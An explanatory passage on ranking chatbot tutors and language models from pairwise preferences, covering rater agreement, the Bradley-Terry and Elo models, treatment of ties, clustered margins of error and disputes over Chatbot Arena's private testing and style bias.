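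Those raters saw two answers to the same question together, which may have helped them use the scale in the same way. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was very poor in a study of short stories that used the same arrangement, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026). Three volunteers rated 50 pairs of stories from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.23 for craft, 0.20 for structure and only 0.04 for originality.

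Yet the average ratings were enough to answer the study's main question of whether models write worse stories when users reveal their requirements one message at a time. Stories written from a complete brief scored about half a point higher for structure, a difference well outside the margin of error. They scored higher in 35 of the 50 pairs and lower in 10. Averaging over many pairs largely made up for the disagreement about each one, as it does with an arena's match-ups.

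### When the judge is a language model

Language models judge differently from people, so results about them can't establish which method suits human reviewers. These results are still useful for an arena that wants to automate some of its reviewing, and they show a risk of pairwise comparison that is harder to test with people.

Whitehouse and colleagues had eight language models score answers, either singly or in pairs, and worked out each model's preferences from its scores. All eight agreed with people more often when they saw both answers together. GPT-4.1 matched people's verdict of win, loss or tie 42 per cent of the time when it saw one answer at a time and 59 per cent when it saw both. With three marked examples but only one answer at a time, it reached 44 per cent. Part of the improvement from pairing may have come from reproducing the conditions of the human raters, who had also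 seen both answers.

Pairwise comparison can also lead a model to judge answers on the wrong features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from a public test and rewrote the one the judging model had rated worse. The rewriting made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but was not meant to improve it. When the model chose between the two answers, it switched to the rewritten one about 35 per cent of the time. When it scored them separately, the order changed only about 9 per cent of the time.

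In another test, the judge only had to check whether two answers followed the formatting instructions. A program had confirmed that both answers followed all of them, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Models that scored the answers separately gave them the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. Models that compared the answers declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases, although their instructions allowed ties.

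Separate scoring was clearly the better method in that second test. The 9 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because a judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely reverse an order, even when one answer is better. The four judges in the study were also small or mid-sized open models that are now well out of date.

The two studies are compatible, because seeing two answers together makes small differences easier to notice, whether they matter, like a tutor's better hint, or not, like its use of emojis.

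The evidence that people react the same way is mixed. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the chatbot with longer replies won 77 per cent of comparisons between whole conversations but only 58 per cent when people rated it and its rival separately. The researchers think that seeing the two together made the difference in length stand out. The chatbot with longer replies may have been more pleasant to talk to, so this doesn't prove that people judged wrongly. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of a preference for length, since chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

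### Asking for both

An organiser who wants both a ranking and an explanation can ask for a preference and a set of ratings, but has to decide which comes first. Google's reviewers filled in the rubric first. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) asked for the preference first in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. More than 1,900 listeners made over 120,000 comparisons. They heard two recordings of the same sentence and gave an overall verdict. The website locked that verdict before showing them six questions about specific aspects, such as clarity, expressiveness and background noise.

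Locking the verdict stops the detailed questions from influencing it, as the rubric may have done in Google's arena. But the verdict may then influence the detailed answers. A listener who has just committed to recording A has a reason to find it clearer and livelier too, so the answers may not be the independent breakdown that Anand and colleagues describe. The researchers could predict the overall verdict from the six detailed answers 86 per cent of the time, even in languages they had not used to build the prediction. This may be because listeners everywhere care about the same qualities, because they adjusted the details to fit their verdict, or both.

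If an arena is mainly meant to produce a ranking, it seems better to lock the preference before scoring the rubric, because any distortion then affects the explanation and not the ranking. An arena meant mainly to show developers what to fix has more reason to start with the rubric.

A graded preference, like the seven-point one in the 2024 LearnLM study, separates narrow wins from clear ones, which a simple choice can't do. Singh and colleagues offered five grades, including a tie, in a separate part of their study. But grades bring back part of the problem with rating scales, because one reviewer's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". This doesn't change which tutor each reviewer prefers, so an organiser can ignore the strengths and still have an ordinary set of preferences. Grades also don't show whether a tutor is good enough to use, since tutor D could be "much better" than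 tutor C and still be one that no school should use.

The usual remedy is to let reviewers reject both tutors. Crowd arenas have used a "both bad" button, and Anand and colleagues offered "both good" and "both bad" instead of a single tie option. These two options distinguish situations that a tie would merge, however the results are later analysed. But a reviewer who presses "both bad" can't also record that D was less bad than C, so the organiser learns that both tutors failed without learning which was better.

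*PairPref* (2026), a test of whether chatbots use what they remember about a person at the right moments, had two people mark every acceptable reply in 400 situations, with a separate option for being unsure. In 20 situations, both found no reply acceptable, though a forced choice would still have produced a winner. At least one of them found none in 46, so they often disagreed about which replies were acceptable. An arena using this method would need several reviewers for each match-up and would have to tell them what "acceptable" meant, for instance that a teacher could let a student use the tutor unsupervised.

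Tutoring reviewers could answer that yes-or-no question for each tutor and still say which one they preferred. They would already have read both transcripts, so the two answers would take very little extra work.

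## From preferences to a ranking

Google's reviewers made 4,306 assessments, each comparing two tutors, and a ranking needs one number per tutor. The share of comparisons a tutor wins depends on its opponents, so a middling tutor that faced only weak opponents can have a better record than a good tutor that faced only strong ones. Arena and Google's learning arena both therefore use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which estimates each system's strength while accounting for its opponents.

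### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives every system a score, written θ. The chance that a reviewer prefers system i to system j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the stronger system's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The model also multiplies odds, so if X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at 3 to 1, X must beat Z at 6 to 1.

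To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the organiser has to fix one system's score. Chatbot Arena set the open model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Shah and colleagues point out that the votes can't determine the scores unless a chain of comparisons links every system to every other.

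Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with describing it in the late 1920s and treats the 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a closely related model in 1927. He assumed that a judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If the variation follows a bell curve, the result is Thurstone's model, and a slightly different curve gives Bradley and Terry's. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites earlier work suggesting that the choice of curve makes little practical difference.

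### Why the scores look like chess ratings

Leaderboards usually show these scores on a scale borrowed from chess. The Elo system, which *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) says has been in use for official chess rankings since the 1960s, updates a player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The organiser chooses K, which controls how far one game can move a rating. With K set at 32, a player with a 61 per cent chance of winning gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

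Chatbot Arena once used Elo, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that Elo's settings can affect the rankings. Elo also gives recent results more weight than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, but not a fixed version of a chatbot. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, from LMArena (now Arena), explains that a score updated after each vote never settles, whereas one fitted to all the votes together does if a true value exists. The order of the votes also doesn't affect a score fitted this way.

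The scale outlived the method. On it, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(chance of winning ÷ chance of losing)

This multiplies a difference in θ by about 174. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* also calls its scores "Elo ratings", although Google's team computed them with a Bradley-Terry model.

### The learning arena in points

Excluding ties, Gemini won 61.0 per cent of its comparisons with ChatGPT-4o. Dividing 61.0 by 39.0 gives odds of 1.56 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of these odds is 0.194, and multiplying it by 400 gives a rating gap of about 78 points. The other win rates convert in the same way.

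| Rival | Preferences that went to Gemini | Odds | Points behind Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 1.56 to 1 | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 2.48 to 1 | 158 |
| o3 | 74.2% | 2.88 to 1 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 4.49 to 1 | 261 |

The odds and points here are converted from the published win rates and are not Google's own figures. Google plotted its scores in a chart and described the order in words, with Gemini first, ChatGPT-4o second, Claude and o3 tied for third, and GPT-4o last. The conversion gives the same order, except that it puts Claude 25 points ahead of o3. That gap could easily be chance, since its margin of error is roughly 59 points either way with about 333 match-ups per rival, so it was reasonable to call the two tied.

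If Gemini was in every match-up, sorting the four rival tutors by how often they lost to it would give the same order as the Bradley-Terry model. The model adds a prediction for pairs of rivals that never met.

### Rivals that never met

Claude's 103-point lead over GPT-4o in the table corresponds to a 64.4 per cent chance of beating it. Thurstone's bell curve gives 63.5 per cent. Allowing for chance errors in the two win rates, and again assuming 333 match-ups for each rival, the predicted chance ranges from about 56 to 72 per cent. This range depends on the model's central assumption, which the data cannot test if no reviewer compared Claude with GPT-4o.

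The assumption could fail because people judge tutors on several qualities at once. Gemini may have beaten GPT-4o mainly by refusing to give answers away. If Claude and GPT-4o both gave answers away, reviewers would have had to compare them on something else, such as warmth or message length. Claude might then win half of those comparisons, or three quarters.

Preferences can also be *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can happen even when every reviewer is consistent. Suppose one reviewer cares most about accuracy and ranks three tutors X, Y, Z. Another cares most about brevity and ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third cares most about encouragement and ranks them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three tutors the same score and predict even contests, although each contest has a clear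 favourite.

An organiser can find a circle like this only if at least three tutors have all been compared with each other, which doesn't happen in a common-opponent design. Because Gemini is in every pair, the model estimates four gaps from four win rates and fits them perfectly whatever the reviewers think. If all ten pairs had been compared, the same four gaps would have had to fit ten win rates, and a poor fit would have been visible.

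The common-opponent design can still estimate scores well. Shah and colleagues compared different patterns of pairings and proved that this one, which they call a star, is among the best, in the sense that its error grows no faster than necessary as the number of items rises. A chain, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse because errors build up along it. In their simulations, the star and the full set of pairs had the smallest errors, but the simulated judges followed Thurstone's model exactly, so intransitivity could not arise.

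With five nearly equal tutors and *n* independent verdicts in total, the star design estimates the gap between Gemini and a rival with a variance of about 16/*n* (on the θ scale), and the gap between two rivals with twice that variance. If the organiser spreads the same number of verdicts evenly over all ten pairs, every gap has a variance of about 16/*n*. Gemini meets each rival less often, but the indirect evidence makes up for it exactly. So if the Bradley-Terry model holds, Google could have tested all ten pairs without losing any precision about its own tutor. If the model fails, however, the indirect evidence is unreliable, and Google would have had far fewer direct comparisons between Gemini and each rival.

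### How much evidence is there?

Margins of error depend on the number of independent pieces of evidence, and the 4,306 assessments are not all independent. Three reviewers of one match-up read the same two conversations, so if the role-player was patient with one tutor and curt with the other, all three verdicts reflect it. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a *cluster*.

Take Gemini's 61 per cent against ChatGPT-4o. Assume that the four rivals had equal shares of the data and that there were no ties. The comparison then rests on about 1,077 assessments of 333 match-ups. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a percentage is

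1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/*n*)

The margin is 2.9 percentage points with *n* = 1,077, which assumes that every assessment is independent. It is 5.2 with *n* = 333, which counts each match-up as a single verdict, as if its reviewers always agreed. In points, Gemini's lead would be between 57 and 99 on the first assumption and between 40 and 117 on the second.

The true margin should lie between these two, at least if we consider only clustering within match-ups. If each match-up has *k* reviewers whose verdicts have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the smaller margin by about √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). With 3.2 reviewers per match-up and ρ at 0.25, roughly the best agreement Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found, the margin would be about 3.6 points.

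The data also cluster by person. The average reviewer made 21 assessments, about five for each rival. Someone who dislikes emojis may vote against ChatGPT-4o all five times, and those votes would reflect that reviewer's taste more than the quality of five separate lessons. Role-players held about seven match-ups each, and their acting habits affect all of them.

Scenarios may matter even more to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about tutoring in general, and there were only 49. If every match-up on the same scenario had the same winner, there would be just 49 independent results and the margin of error would be about 14 points, so a 61 per cent win rate would be compatible with no real lead. That extreme case is unrealistic, but the margin could still be larger than 5.2 points.

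### Allowing for clusters

One remedy is *hierarchical regression*, which splits each judgement into parts:

preference = average lead + this reviewer's leaning + this scenario's leaning + leftover noise

The regression estimates all the parts together, including how much reviewers and scenarios typically vary. Suppose one reviewer makes 60 judgements and nearly all of them favour Gemini. An ordinary average would count each judgement equally. The regression can attribute much of the preference to that reviewer's taste, so those 60 judgements affect the average lead less than 60 from different people would. It also avoids drawing strong conclusions about the taste of someone who has made only two or three judgements, by assuming that it is probably close to everyone else's.

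*LearnLM* applied this method to the seven-point preferences in December 2024 and correctly explains that repeated judgements by the same person would otherwise make the results look too certain. Its regressions allowed for differences between participants and between scenarios, but do not seem to have included a separate term for the match-up. Without one, any shared effect on three reviewers of reading the same two conversations, beyond the effect of the scenario, would have counted as independent noise, so the published ranges may be slightly too narrow.

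Another remedy is resampling, or the *bootstrap*. The computer draws assessments at random from the data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new set as large as the original. Some assessments appear more than once and others not at all. The computer then fits the ranking to the new set and repeats the process hundreds of times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting scores gives the range of uncertainty.

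To account for clusters, the computer has to draw whole match-ups, each with all its reviewers' verdicts, or whole reviewers, each with everything they judged, rather than single assessments. A score that depends heavily on a few people will then change noticeably whenever the draw leaves them out. Reviewers judge many match-ups and match-ups have several reviewers, so drawing one kind of cluster doesn't fully account for the other. A careful organiser could run both versions and report the wider range.

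*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports bootstrapped ranges for its rankings but doesn't specify whether the team resampled assessments, match-ups or people. The choice probably matters little for Gemini's 261-point lead over GPT-4o, but much more for its 78-point lead over ChatGPT-4o.

The same doubt applies to the speech study by Anand and colleagues. The researchers resampled their preferences 500 times and got margins of only two to six points for the seven systems. Their listeners made an average of about 63 comparisons each, but the researchers don't mention keeping each listener's comparisons together when they describe the method. If they resampled comparisons individually, the margins are probably too small.

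Anand and colleagues also tested how many listeners a leaderboard needs. With five systems, about 200 listeners were enough to produce nearly the same order as the full data, but the ranges around the scores were still about 17 points wide on average. An arena can therefore get the order roughly right with far fewer listeners than it takes to show whether two neighbouring systems really differ.

### What to do with ties

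The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, and leaving them out makes a small lead look larger. In the medical side study in *LearnLM*, the physician educators' average preference for LearnLM on better teaching was only 6.1 per cent. An equally accurate summary of the same answers, which counts only which tutor they favoured and not by how much, gives LearnLM a "clear majority" on every question.

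Leaving out ties can also change the order of two rivals. Suppose 100 reviewers compare Gemini with tutor Y, and 28 prefer Gemini, 12 prefer Y and 60 call it a tie. Another 100 compare Gemini with tutor Z, and 65 prefer Gemini, 35 prefer Z and none call it a tie. Without ties, Gemini beats Y 70 per cent of the time and Z 65 per cent, so Z ranks above Y. If each tie instead counts as half a win for both sides, Gemini's shares are 58 per cent against Y and 65 per cent against Z, so Y ranks above Z.

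Chatbot Arena has used the half-win method. According to Huang and colleagues, the site counted each decided vote as two matches with the same winner, and each tie as one win and one loss. Google's team says it followed Chatbot Arena in computing its ratings but does not say whether it treated ties the same way. If it did, the gaps in Google's chart would be smaller than those in the table above.

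The half-win method has its own fault, because it treats ten ties the same as five wins for each tutor. Ten ties suggest that the tutors are hard to tell apart, while five wins each suggest that reviewers can tell them apart but disagree about which is better. Statisticians have therefore extended the model to predict ties. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) mentions two versions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970).

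Rao and Kupper's model adds a threshold, η. A reviewer names a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than the threshold:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ − η))

The chance that j wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If η is zero, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If two equally good tutors tie a third of the time, η is about 0.69, or 120 points. Davidson's model also makes ties most likely between equal systems, but it keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

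Suppose a third of the assessments comparing Gemini with ChatGPT-4o were ties, with Gemini winning 40.7 per cent and losing 26.0 per cent. Fitting each method to those figures gives Gemini the following leads.

| Treatment of ties | Gemini's lead over ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 78 points |
| Count each as half a win for both | 51 points |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 58 points |
| Davidson's model | 78 points |

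The leads differ because a point means something different in each method, so scores from two leaderboards are comparable only if both treat ties the same way. Davidson's model gives the same lead as leaving ties out, but it also estimates how often reviewers will see no difference, which a school choosing between two tutors would probably want to know. Publishing the number of wins, losses and ties for each pair would let readers apply any of these methods.

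### Removing a few votes

Margins of error describe how much a ranking might change with a new random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the winner, if they could choose which ones.

Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so the researchers used a formula to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two systems. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Any change they report is therefore real, but the shortcut may have missed smaller sets of votes whose removal would also have displaced the leader.

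Removing just two of the 57,477 votes in one Chatbot Arena dataset moved the top rank from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were losses by the version originally in second place, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry score. If a system has an estimated 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. When the researchers showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, it judged both to be unlike what a typical user would prefer.

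The table shows how many votes the researchers had to remove to change the leader in other collections of comparisons. Vision Arena, Webdev Arena and Search Arena are specialised offshoots of Chatbot Arena. MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written multi-turn questions.

| Comparisons | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
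| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The ranking from expert-judged data was by far the hardest to overturn. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because of the experts and the carefully designed questions. The questions seem to matter more, since MT-bench's ranking was also much harder to overturn than those of the public arenas when a language model did the judging. The choice of models matters too, because the researchers found that a ranking is easier to overturn when the scores are close. MT-bench compared only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were always likely to be further apart than two versions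 of GPT-4.

The Chatbot Arena result is alarming only if one puts great weight on first place. Nobody would remove exactly those two votes by accident, and a ranking that showed the top two systems as tied would have been accurate with or without them. Showing margins of error doesn't always solve the problem, though. Huang and colleagues found arenas where one system led clearly even after allowing for those margins, but no longer did when they removed a small share of the votes.

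The same test is easy to apply to the learning arena if Gemini was in every match-up, because then only the votes between Gemini and ChatGPT-4o affect the gap between them. Assuming no ties in their 1,077 assessments, Gemini led by about 657 votes to 420. Removing about 237 of Gemini's wins, or 5.5 per cent of all the assessments in the arena, would bring the two level. Ties would lower that number, but first place would still be much harder to overturn than on any of the leaderboards in the table. Third place was easier to overturn, since removing about 43 of Claude's wins over Gemini, or 1 per cent of the assessments, would have put o3 ahead of Claude.

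## Expert panels compared with crowd votes

Google's panel and Arena differ in four ways, and any of them could explain a case where a teacher on the panel prefers tutor B and a visitor to Arena prefers tutor A. The disagreement may not be due to the teacher's greater knowledge of teaching, even though that is the obvious explanation.

Visitors to Arena judge responses to their own requests, so they know whether they got what they wanted, while the teachers in Google's study read conversations that colleagues acted out. Arena's prompts are whatever visitors type, whereas Google's team wrote 49 scenarios. Arena gets its votes free and can collect millions, but Google had to recruit experts for its 4,306 assessments.

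An organiser can change one of these without changing the others, for example by asking teachers to judge conversations that visitors have already had. Several recent projects have done something like this, and they are more informative than a direct comparison between experts and crowds.

### What a crowd does well

Crowds bring questions that a panel of experts would not think to write. Chiang and colleagues used a program to sort early Arena prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1 per cent of the prompts. The crowd's questions also change as new people find new uses for chatbots, while Google's scenarios stay the same until somebody rewrites them. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025.

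The votes also arrive quickly. Constantin reported that visitors had submitted more than 10 million by June 2026. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows Google's Gemini 4 Neon first appearing on the leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026 with 5,555 votes, more than the experts in Google's learning arena cast in total. The site also publishes much of its data, and a good deal of the criticism below depends on it.

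Having many voters doesn't make them typical, though. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. An English teacher choosing a tutor would learn little from ten times as many votes from the same sort of people. An open site also attracts people who try to rig the vote, so its operators have to screen for suspicious votes.

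### Did the crowd agree with experts?

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked the crowd's votes by having two experts judge the answers from 160 randomly chosen battles. In each battle, GPT-4-Turbo had faced a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts judged the answers blind, spending three to five minutes on each pair and checking facts with a search engine.

The researchers reported that the crowd agreed with the experts 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the experts with each other 79 to 90 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its rivals. Visitors preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81 per cent of the time, and the first expert 89 per cent. Two judges who chose it at those rates, but otherwise at random, would still agree about 75 per cent of the time. The chance levels in the table come from the same calculation,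 applied to the published win rates. They are rough, because they count every battle that GPT-4-Turbo did not win as a loss.

| Judges | Agreement, Llama-2-13B battles | Chance level | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

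In the Llama-2-13B battles, the crowd agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance, while the experts agreed with each other much more often. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, the second expert agreed more often with the crowd than with the first expert. The study is therefore weak evidence that one visitor's vote is as good as one expert's.

It is better evidence that both groups would choose the same winner. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than visitors did, by 6 to 13 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Random mistakes would have this effect, because they pull every win rate towards 50 per cent. The gaps in a ranking then look smaller, but with enough votes the order stays the same.

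Both experts were graduate students at Berkeley who judged whatever topics the sample contained, so "expert" meant little more than "careful" here. The earlier study *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 58 "expert-level" judges, who were also mostly graduate students. Their votes make up the expert-judged MT-bench data, whose ranking was very hard to overturn by removing votes.

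The students also did not know what each visitor wanted. A visitor in a hurry may have been right to prefer a short answer that an expert marked down as incomplete.

### The Llama 4 dispute and private testing

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were confused because they didn't find it that good, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it had released to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the leaderboard's operators that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators also changed the leaderboard's rules.

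Later that month, researchers from Cohere and several universities described a wider problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They acknowledged that Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard. They analysed about 2 million battles and found that companies were entering unreleased models under false names, seeing how visitors voted, and then choosing which version to release. They counted 27 such variants entered by Meta between January and March 2025, 10 by Google and none by universities.

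A company that picks the best of many variants can gain through luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The company can also gain because some variants really suit Arena's voters better, whether or not they are better at anything else.

The researchers tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. Chance can easily produce a 17-point gap, but the 38-point gap between the different versions is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

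The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. The researchers' simulation is hard to rely on because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new visitors vote.

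New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of having picked the variant that voters like best. Arena considers that advantage a good thing, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Willison objected that if companies can hide their other scores, the site is encouraging them to game it. He seems to be right whenever what voters like differs from what makes a model useful, as it apparently did with Maverick.

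### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent.

To test how useful the data might be for training, the researchers trained three copies of a small model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy that got 70 per cent of its training data from Arena won 49.9 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent, so the training had probably taught the model to please a particular audience.

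Arena objected that a language model, rather than visitors, had judged those comparisons. That does limit the result, but real prompts do repeat. About 7.3 per cent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Some of the dispute was about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent, when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's figure.

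Arena also denied having a secret policy. It said its rules on testing had been public since March 2024, any company could enter as many variants as the system could handle, and Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The researchers had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and permanent publication of every private score.

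Expert judges would not prevent any of this. A company that runs its own expert arena can also test several versions privately and publish only the best one's result.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters on Arena tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate this preference from the quality of the answers by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model. For length alone, the model becomes

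log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

where γ measures how much voters reward length. Dividing by the total means that 520 words against 500 counts as almost no difference (0.02), while 40 against 20 counts as a large one (0.33). The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. A computer estimates the style terms and the models' scores together, and the scores then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

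Answer length influenced votes more than any other style feature. When Arena corrected its ranking for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, Arena also began correcting for emojis and tone. Answers with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. The version of Maverick that Meta had entered dropped once the ranking was corrected for tone and style.

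The correction treats padding and useful detail alike. Li and colleagues note that a step-by-step explanation may be both longer and better. With tutors, short replies can also be good or bad. A tutor that solves the whole quadratic writes more than one that asks what the two terms have in common, so the correction would favour the tutor that asks. But it would give the same advantage to a tutor that wrote only "the roots are 0 and −2".

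### Arena in late 2026

The leading models are now so close that small effects of this kind can change their order. In the November 2026 leaderboard, four models scored 1,527, 1,520, 1,513 and 1,511, with margins of error between 5 and 10 points. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. Voters who have a preference choose a model with a seven-point lead about 51 per cent of the time. Even with the 26-point gap between first and tenth place, they choose the higher-ranked model less than 54 per cent of the time.

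Models' scores differ more on narrower tasks. On the web-page building leaderboard, 81 points separated first and tenth place, which gives the first-placed model an expected win rate of about 61 per cent against the tenth. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on that leaderboard and seventh overall, although the two entries used different reasoning settings. A school choosing a chatbot tutor has no reason to assume that the best general chatbot is the best at teaching.

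Arena opened a paid evaluation service for AI laboratories and other companies in September 2025. Constantin reported that the service's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not continue at that rate. Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, though Google had a more direct conflict of interest in its own arena. This doesn't mean that payment affects Arena's rankings, but it makes clear rules on private testing more important.

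### Same crowd, harder questions

In November 2025, LMArena introduced a ranking called Arena Expert, based only on votes about expert-level prompts. According to its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model checks whether each prompt shows the reasoning or knowledge of an expert, and about 5.5 per cent do.

Votes on expert prompts separate the models more clearly than votes on prompts in general. With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points on expert prompts and 56 on general prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,460 and 1,465 on general prompts, but 1,545 and 1,440 on expert prompts. The gap on expert prompts would give Claude about 65 per cent of the votes between the two.

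Part of the reason is probably that most good models can answer an easy question well. In a test by Chiang and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 97 per cent of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53 per cent of those about film recommendations.

Arena Expert changes the prompts but doesn't check the voters' expertise. *Studying the Frontier* describes them as "expert users", but the language model is given only what they typed. One of the published expert prompts is a request for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might write that, but so might a student who couldn't tell whether the proof was right. A wider spread of scores doesn't prove better judgement either, since voters who all make the same mistake would also separate the models clearly.

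### Same kind of questions, chosen voters

HUMAINE, run by the research-recruitment company Prolific, uses paid participants from the United States and Britain instead of self-selected visitors. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topics, talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then compared them on five questions. The researchers weighted the answers to match census data. HUMAINE has since grown from 28 models to 33, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

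Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. A leaderboard whose voters are mostly young could therefore have a different winner from one with a normal mix of ages, however many votes it collects.

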